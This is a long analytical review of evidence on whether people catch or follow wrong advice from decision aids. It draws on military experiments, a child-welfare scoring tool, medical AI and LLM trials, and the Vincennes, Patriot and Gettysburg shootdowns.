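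| Easy trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of trials with right advice | about 89% | about 90% |
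| Wrong answers in untimed practice | 23% | 48% |

The paper's own regression, which includes only trials with wrong advice, gives nearly the same corrected rates, 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public. Cadets therefore still followed wrong advice less often than the public, although both groups followed it about twice as often as the headline figures suggest.

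The aversion figures are not credible. A person can reject right advice only after first giving the wrong answer. If all 229 cases were real rejections, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89% of the trials in which the AI was right. That is hardly possible, since guessing between the two options would be wrong only 50% of the time and the same cadets had been wrong in only 23% of their practice answers. The paper describes counting only cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the counts make sense only if they include cadets who agreed with the AI from the start and so had no reason to change their answer.

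If the cadets were as accurate under the time limit as in practice, they started with the wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 trials where the advice was right. They switched to the right answer in about 29 of these and kept the wrong one in about 30. Only those 30 were real rejections of the advice, which makes the false-alarm rate about 12%, not 44% or 89%.

Under the same assumption, cadets would have started with the right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials with wrong advice and abandoned it in 20. That leaves 179, a hit rate of roughly 70%. This is lower than the 92% that the corrected figure of 8% might suggest, because wrong advice could agree with a cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft, and the error then got through without his changing his answer. Together the two rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.7, close to that of the hypothetical unhurried reviewer in the first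 section. Time limits probably made the cadets less accurate than they had been in practice, in which case both rates were worse than these estimates.

### What set the cadets apart

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works, but the experiment trained nobody and compared two groups that differed in many ways besides training. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, including Russia and China. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, and they took part three years later, when far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time does not matter because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. Participants don't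 need that knowledge for their first answer, but they may need it to decide whether to believe an AI.

The regression controls for some of these differences, namely age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background. With these held constant, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower, with a confidence interval from roughly 20% to 80%. None of the other factors had a detectable effect. If AI education explained the result, AI background, a measure that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience, should have mattered. The cadets were harder to mislead, but the reason could have been general military training, selection, motivation or nationality. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

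Attitudes to AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice either. This matters because attitude surveys are much easier to run than experiments with planted errors. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey experiment that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies to see which made American service members more willing to work with them. That willingness is useful to know about, but it is a poor measure of how many errors people catch.

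Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the message described the adviser as well tested as when it described it as still in testing, while it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside a laboratory it would be sensible, since a tested system usually deserves more trust than an untested one. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to accuracy, and the "well tested" adviser was wrong half the time, so the cadets were relying on a label they could not check. A staff that does the same will be fine while the label is true, but will be slow to notice when an aid that passed its tests last year has since deteriorated.

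The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because cadets who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. It did not test the effect of time pressure either, because everyone worked against the clock and the time limits varied with the difficulty of the picture.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

The West Point cadets treated the AI and the human analyst much alike, but Israeli personnel did not. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting aid. It appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July and is the only study in this section published in an independent peer-reviewed journal. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), there was strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected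 collateral damage was high. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes in more detail what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was widest for strikes with high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

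This is good evidence that a large group of military users did not defer to software more than to people. It contradicts the common claim of automation bias in the legal literature, which Shereshevsky criticises as often asserted without evidence. But the experiments compared trust in the aid with trust in human officers, not with the aid's accuracy. If officers approve 80% of strikes on a human analyst's word and 65% on an aid's, and half the targets from each source are wrong, this study's measure would class the officers as averse to the aid, even though they trust it too much and trust the analyst even more.

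For the same reason, it isn't clear that closing the gap was an improvement. If the aid is as accurate as the intelligence officers, people should treat the two alike. If it is less accurate, the explanations removed a justified reluctance. To tell which is true, we would need a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which can't be worked out from a difference in approvals.

A commenter on Schneier's post, who apparently had the full paper, wrote that the second experiment showed participants three items of source data with each strike scenario. The commenter also wrote that men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, some of the variation in approvals came from participants' feelings about the enemy, which a better aid would not change.

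### Drone operators and an obviously wrong recommendation

In *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, military cadets and officers played drone operators who had to decide whether to bomb a position. They worked with or without an AI's recommendation, under high or low time pressure, and the experiment deliberately included some obviously wrong recommendations. AI support made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations.

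Time pressure did not make this worse, which surprised the researchers. It also did not significantly change people's moral decisions when they worked without the AI. The lack of a worsening effect fits Shaw and Nave's finding that a 30-second limit only slightly increased people's willingness to accept wrong answers. It should reassure a targeting staff only a little, because the experiment did not test errors that take a search to find, only obvious ones that a hurried reviewer can catch without looking anything up.

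Participants also felt less responsible for their decisions when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure, although they seemed to regain some of that feeling when the AI was wrong. But people can react this way only to errors they recognise. If the error comes from a stale database record that looks like any other, they might go on feeling less responsible.

### Labels that made no difference

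Participants in an Australian simulation may have ignored the aid altogether. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The Australian Army funded the research, and its research centre published the article.

The trainees acted as gunners at a remote weapon station, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past a colleague. They shot by clicking a mouse, and were to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had labels like those of vision software, which draws boxes around objects and names them, and some of these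 labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, perhaps because the experimenters had warned them that the labels could be wrong. They conclude that writers who expect great benefits from such aids and writers who expect great harm may both be wrong to assume that soldiers will pay attention to the aids.

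The study was too small to establish that labels have no effect. Even its most precise estimate is consistent with a correct label lowering the odds of a right decision by a third, or raising them by a half, compared with the average clip.

The trainees also judged one set of clips poorly by eye. In these clips, a stranger emerged from a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, the trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time in the sharper version when he carried a rifle, but correctly held fire only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera. In the blurrier version, they held fire for the camera only about 14% of the time. A correct label could have prevented many of those shootings if the trainees had believed it. In the other set of clips, they were right about 95% of the time, so the labels could do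 little to improve their decisions.

This result illustrates why independence from an aid is not always a virtue. The trainees were not measurably misled by wrong labels, but they also got no measurable benefit from correct ones in a situation where they badly needed help.

### Why the results differ from the laboratory's

These studies show less aversion to decision aids than their conclusions suggest. The Israeli personnel were averse to the aid compared with human officers, the Australians were indifferent to it, and the drone operators relied on it too much. At West Point, most of the apparent aversion consisted of cases where cadets agreed with the aid. Still, when wrong advice contradicted a cadet's correct first answer, the cadet followed it perhaps 10% of the time, far less often than in laboratory studies. Skitka's students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions in their simulated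 cockpit, and the people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle studies followed about 80% of the wrong answers they received.

This is probably due in part to the cadets having to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so following it meant abandoning what they had just worked out. People solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles could ask the assistant before forming a view. The cadets also had only one task, while Skitka's students were flying an aircraft. Most targeting aids present the recommendation first, to people with other work to do, so a real staff may be less resistant to bad advice than the cadets were.

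Higher stakes are a popular explanation for aversion, and the Israeli results support it, since the gap between software and human officers grew with the expected civilian harm. But the drone operators followed wrong advice even though bombing a position is also a grave decision. Perhaps stakes matter mainly when rejecting the advice is also the cautious choice. An officer who doubts a recommendation to strike can protect civilians by refusing it. The cautious choice is much less clear if an aid wrongly reports that a building is empty of civilians or that an approaching aircraft is harmless. The stakes in all these experiments were imaginary, and no participant had to justify refusing a strike to troops under fire.

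The experimenters also told people different things about how far to trust the aid. The Australians heard that the labels could be wrong, while the West Point cadets were more willing to change their answers when they read that the adviser was well tested. But Skitka's students had heard a warning similar to the Australians', and it seems not to have helped them. A warning may work when the other evidence fills the screen, as it did in the Australian clips, and fail when people have to remember to look for it. If headquarters has bought and approved an aid and ordered a unit to use it, the aid will seem much more like the well-tested adviser than like the fallible labels.

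The choice of score may matter more than any of this, because the same behaviour can look like algorithm aversion in one study and good monitoring in another. A West Point cadet who never read the AI's advice would have scored zero for automation bias and about 50% for algorithm aversion. A student who ignored the aid in Skitka's cockpit study would also have followed none of its wrong instructions, but her correct button presses would not have been recorded as rejections of its advice.

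### A few minutes, alone

None of these experiments tested a whole staff over days. The median West Point cadet finished in 12 minutes, including the questionnaire, and the Australian clips lasted about four minutes in total. In the classic gauge-monitoring experiments, the effect of steady automation took about 20 minutes to show. People who make ten or twelve decisions with an unfamiliar aid have had no chance to grow complacent or to learn its particular weaknesses, so longer use could improve or worsen detection.

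Participants also made their decisions individually, with no colleague who had already approved the target, no handover at the end of a shift and no commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can produce over-reliance even if its members are not biased, through procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. They suggest testing this with teams.

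The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 and 2026 come closer to staff work because they gave AI tools to battle-management teams, who match aircraft and weapons to problems as they arise. The experiments are exercises that the Air Force itself publicised, not peer-reviewed studies. Such exercises can show how quickly a team produces workable plans with and without software, but they can show whether the team would notice a bad plan only if the organisers plant some.

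## Civilian cases in which a working tool was known to be wrong

Outside war, researchers can sometimes find out how trained people handle a tool's errors in their own field. Some organisations keep records good enough for researchers to work out later what a tool should have shown, and medical researchers can give doctors false advice on cases where the researchers already know the right answer. The best evidence from a tool in daily use comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

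### A hotline with the wrong scores

Hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores most calls from 1 to 20. It uses the family's welfare, criminal justice and health records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

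The county later discovered that some of the tool's live database queries had been returning zero instead of the family's real history, so many families received lower risk scores than they would have with the right data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw up to December 2017 with the scores they should have seen, and with what the workers did.

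The workers treated wrong scores differently from right ones. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations mostly supported their decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others in that band. Workers also investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

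The workers had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the tool's query had returned zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the time workers had to inspect those records and their having learned to do the job without a score. The tool displayed a number without reasons. The researchers suspect that a list of the inputs could have exposed the fault, or could have persuaded workers that they didn't need to read the file.

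### Correcting scores without finding the fault

The workers still followed many of the wrong scores. By the figures above, they investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls and closed about 40% of the calls in the 11-to-15 band whose scores were too low. Some of those closures may have been right, since the tool did not tell workers to close a call that scored 12, and the recalculated score, though better, is still only an estimate of risk.

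A follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), under the same main title and with a slightly different sample, found that 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had a flag had none. Workers investigated about 77% of these calls whether or not the flag appeared, so the missing flags don't seem to have prevented many investigations. Workers closed the remaining unflagged calls, roughly 450, without needing to ask a supervisor.

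If investigating a call counts as rejecting a score that is too low, the rates in the 11-to-15 band correspond to a d′ of about 0.8. The d′ for false flags is about 0.2. Both are well below the estimate of 1.7 for the West Point cadets, although the cadets had a much simpler task and nobody asked the call workers whether a score was wrong. The result for false flags is also uncertain because the 2022 sample contained only 41 of them, too few to distinguish a rate of 57% from one of 66%. The follow-up's regressions are weak evidence of the opposite, that a false flag made an investigation more likely than the family's risk warranted.

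None of this proves that a worker noticed a wrong score. Someone who ignored the tool and judged every call on its merits would also have investigated more of the families whose real risk was higher than their score indicated. The workers did not ignore the tool entirely, since the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it arrived. But in the 2022 data, rates were high even where the flag was missing. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that many of these calls still had fairly high scores, and that the tool's arrival may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

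The workers also do not seem to have found the underlying fault. In the follow-up's data, 8,488 of 10,946 displayed scores, or 78%, differed from the recalculated ones. Most of the differences were small, and some arose because the facts of a case had changed since the call. Still, the tool was wrong in a consistent direction for much of its first 17 months, and experienced daily users compensated for the errors case by case. A targeting staff could likewise reject some of the bad recommendations from an aid that had drifted, without headquarters learning that the aid needed repair.

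Workers were also much better at raising scores that were too low than at discounting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. That suits a hotline, where an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than leaving a child in danger. In a targeting cell, the same habit would mean adding targets that the aid had ranked low, and mistakes would harm the people at those coordinates.

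### Clinicians and a biased model

Hospital clinicians did worse in a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, according to The Hospitalist, a professional magazine. Each judged whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from a normal AI model for some cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for others. About half also saw an explanatory image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

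Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The normal model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but that 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. Yet the explanations revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that in patients over 80 the explanations highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia.

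These clinicians had the patient's symptoms and other findings, but this evidence from outside the model was not enough to protect them from its errors, though it may have limited the damage. When both models came with explanations, the clinicians' accuracy differed by 13.5 points between the normal and the biased model. This was far less than the differences among radiologists who had little evidence besides the image that the AI had supposedly read.

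### Ten right answers first

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

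The table compares the results with those of a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked some harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery), and the last column covers those false alarms.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Change, in points | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI → with a false AI finding |
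|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 | 63.3% → 23.3% (−40.0) |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 | 60.0% → 46.7% (−13.3) |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 | 63.3% → 63.3% (0) |

The mammography figures compare radiologists' accuracy under wrong advice with their accuracy under correct advice, not with their unaided accuracy, so part of each drop comes from losing correct advice. Even so, the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the system had labelled wrongly. With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a supervisor who watched them only while the system worked could not have told who would cope when it failed.

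On average, the most experienced readers in the aneurysm study were not misled, but that average comes from only 30 ratings. The difference in tasks may also explain some of the contrast with the BI-RADS study. An expert can often tell that a marked spot is a normal branch of an artery, whereas a suggested BI-RADS rating can be wrong and still look defensible. Armed forces should probably expect experience to help, but not rely on a few experienced people to catch errors that everyone else misses.

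### Doctors given flawed language-model advice

A wrong BI-RADS rating is a single number, whereas a language model's answer also comes with an argument, which gives the doctor more to check and may be more persuasive.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could also use their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received sound recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

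Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled doctors' leading diagnosis was right about 62% of the time on the flawed cases, about 29 points below the other group. The flawed advice did this much harm even though reading it was optional. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

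The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from doctors being misled and how much from their lacking good advice. Even after 20 hours of training, more than many staff officers are likely to get on a new aid, doctors still missed many of the errors.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the design favours the traffic light, because the researchers had planted the errors in one model's output and the other three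 had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. If all four models were given the same outdated intelligence report, the light might well be green for a wrong recommendation.

Two other studies suggest that people can doubt bad advice and still follow it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorized the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. The military equivalent is an analyst who correctly describes a vehicle as a truck but leaves the strike nomination in place because the aid gives it a high score.

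In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors gave an initial diagnosis, saw a model's answer, and then gave a second diagnosis. When the model's answer was misleading, they tended to rate it as neutral or poor, but their diagnoses usually stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because the published comparison groups doctors whose diagnoses got worse with those who kept a correct diagnosis despite bad advice.

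### Which of these conditions a military staff has

The call workers' main advantage was an independent source of information. Callers told them things that the tool never received, and the files let them bypass the broken query. Some military staffs have an equivalent, such as an analyst with live footage or a liaison officer who can telephone a unit nearby, but a lawyer who sees only the target folder does not. The workers were also lucky that the fault lay in how the tool read the records and not in the records themselves, so they could find the correct information by opening the file. If a military database still lists a school as a barracks, staff who open the record will find the same error.

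Such a source also has to be quick to consult. People defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education. Time alone is not enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed many of the AI's errors. A staff preparing a target list weeks before a war may have more time than that, but during a campaign it may have little more than a minute per target, which is too short for most checks of the kind the call workers made.

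Hurried reviewers are most likely to catch errors that look implausible. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) put intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward and showed them safe and unsafe AI treatment recommendations. In a pilot, doctors had agreed 93% of the time on which recommendations were unsafe, and in the experiment doctors looked more at the unsafe ones. But clinicians in the JAMA trial were misled despite seeing a plainly irrelevant explanation, perhaps because the diagnosis that came with it was believable. Military staffs will see some absurd outputs, such as a ship detected in a desert, but outdated records and invented reports usually look normal, and enemies build decoys to make the aid's errors believable.

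None of these studies isolates the effect of feedback on outcomes. The hotline's investigations showed what became of the families that workers screened in, but much less about those they turned away, and the papers do not establish how much individual workers learned about either group. In the mammography study, the early run of correct suggestions may have taught readers only to trust the system. Targeting staffs are less able than the hotline to find out whether their decisions were right. Assessments after a strike can show that a building has collapsed without showing whether it was the right building, and a target that the staff wrongly rejected may never come up again. Exercises with planted errors could provide the feedback, if the organisers told each reviewer afterwards which errors they had missed.

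## Air defence shootdowns by Aegis and Patriot crews

Like the Allegheny hotline studies, inquiries into mistaken shootdowns can sometimes compare what people believed with the facts, because warships and aircraft record much of what happened. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers, and Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, are older than the AI decision aids of the 2020s and follow fixed rules instead of learning from data. But their crews have a similar job to the users of those aids, because they must decide quickly whether to believe a labelled track on a screen.

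### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony, in places second by second.

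Vincennes detected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as a standing order required for tracks from Iran. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder answered an electronic challenge with a Mode III code, which both airliners and military aircraft can send. About three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate indicator. The ship's intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, so he announced a possible F-14.

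The Airbus was not sending a Mode II code. The supervisor had aimed the indicator at the airfield, and its range setting didn't follow the Airbus unless he adjusted it by hand, so he may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen that the senior officers watched.

Fogarty estimated that Captain Will Rogers first heard of the threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed Fogarty's report, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the ship had detected no electronic emissions to support the identification. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and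 a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment from the desks around him.

As the aircraft came closer, the crew's account of its altitude diverged from the ship's data. At 15 miles, Aegis showed it at about 11,000 feet, while one controller later recalled 7,700. When the ship fired its missiles, the aircraft was at 12,950 feet and climbing, but several crew members put it at 8,000 feet or lower. The tactical information coordinator kept announcing over the internal circuit that it was descending, and was shouting by the end, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

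Three others supported the coordinator, though it is not clear that they reached the same conclusion independently. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person already sure of what is happening misperceives whatever contradicts it. Crist thought this was the most reasonable explanation.

The crew may also have confused two track numbers. The ships' data link had replaced the airliner's original number, 4474, with 4131, and a British warship then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The strike aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 that two of his colleagues recalled for the airliner, though the match may be a coincidence. The airliner was actually flying at about 380 knots.

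### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

In a common version of the story, Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. The first leaks from the inquiry encouraged this view. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* cited Pentagon sources who said overwrought sailors had misread the radar data.

They had misread it, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The Mode III code could not prove that the aircraft was civilian either, since an attacker could send one as a disguise. The shared screen showed "F-14" only because a crew member had entered it, so an officer who trusted the screen completely would have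 made the same mistake as the crew.

The display layout also made the correct altitude easy to miss. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so it appeared only on the small readout at each console. Rogers did not usually read his because he thought his operators were better trained to do so. *Machine Failing* (2024) places more weight on design problems like this layout, and uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents.

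It is unclear whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the false report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because in his reconstruction the first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain correctly judged it no threat. One of his reasons was the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, which suggests that he had accepted the wrong label. The aircraft was also passing Sides instead of heading straight for it. Two of his crew concluded that it was an airliner on a pilgrimage flight to Mecca and said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing them.

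### A Tornado classified as a missile

In Kuwait in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft, whereas in the Vincennes case people made the classification error. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, whose account is roughly as follows.

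Patriot's software classified targets as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, based on their flight profile and lack of an IFF response. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards its base. The battery challenged it electronically and got no answer. The aircraft's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

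The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

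The crew challenged the track, but the system had already counted the lack of an answer as evidence of a missile, so the check could hardly have changed their minds. How suspicious a crew should be of silence depends on how many friendly aircraft fail to answer. Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel's review of Patriot's performance, found that Mode 4 had worked very poorly during the invasion, as it had in many exercises. It also reported 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If IFF had failed on 1% of those sorties, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, or about 45 for every ballistic missile engaged. The flight profile was meant to distinguish these aircraft from missiles, so setting such broad criteria for it was dangerous.

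Patriot crews were involved in about eleven engagements, and two were wrongful, an error rate of nearly one in five. The rate is tiny if measured against every observation of a friendly aircraft. The panel estimated that the system's batteries, numbering around 60, could have made millions of these observations because there were so many aircraft to watch.

### Why standby did not prevent the next loss

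After the Tornado's loss, Patriot commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s.

Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but only a ready launcher in automatic mode. Putting the launchers on standby kept the system from firing, which seemed to put a person back in control. But it also made the order to ready the launchers an order to fire.

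Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. Its PAC-3 interceptor uses its own seeker to find the target as it approaches. With no ballistic missile present, it found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

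If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, someone would still have had a decision to make after the same order. Standby also did not help anyone recognise a false track. The pause was useful only if someone had better information to consult during it and knew that the order to ready the launchers would end it.

An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He doubted that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft, since they had fired at what the system had classified as a missile.

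### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the shootdowns. Vane was already worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He asked how anyone could stay alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

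Hawley blamed the Army more than the crews. Near misses in automatic mode had been reported during the 1991 Gulf War, but Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles had made the Army complacent. It then used less experienced crews, shortened their training, and taught them drills instead of judgment. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

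This diagnosis deserves more weight than most explanations offered after an accident because Hawley had largely written it in 1992, in a paper warning about automated air defence. An investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But Hawley is judging his own prediction, and he concedes that his field is much better at predicting the kinds of error than the number.

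Lack of vigilance is also a poor explanation of the Tornado's loss. Participants in the laboratory experiments missed faults because they were looking elsewhere, whereas the Patriot crew saw the track and responded within a minute. A more alert crew would have seen the same symbol and received no reply from the Tornado either. The crew needed a reason to think that the system could be wrong and another source of information to check it against.

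The Defense Science Board likewise called for operators to have more control, with changes to Patriot's software, displays and training, and for better communication between air defence systems. It also found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Crews who routinely waited for certainty might have let some of those missiles through.

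### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years later, a US crew again shot down an American jet, this time from a ship responsible for tracking its own side's aircraft. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was the air and missile defence commander for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). The group had been in the Red Sea for a week and had launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen hours earlier. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

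Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One hit, and both crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

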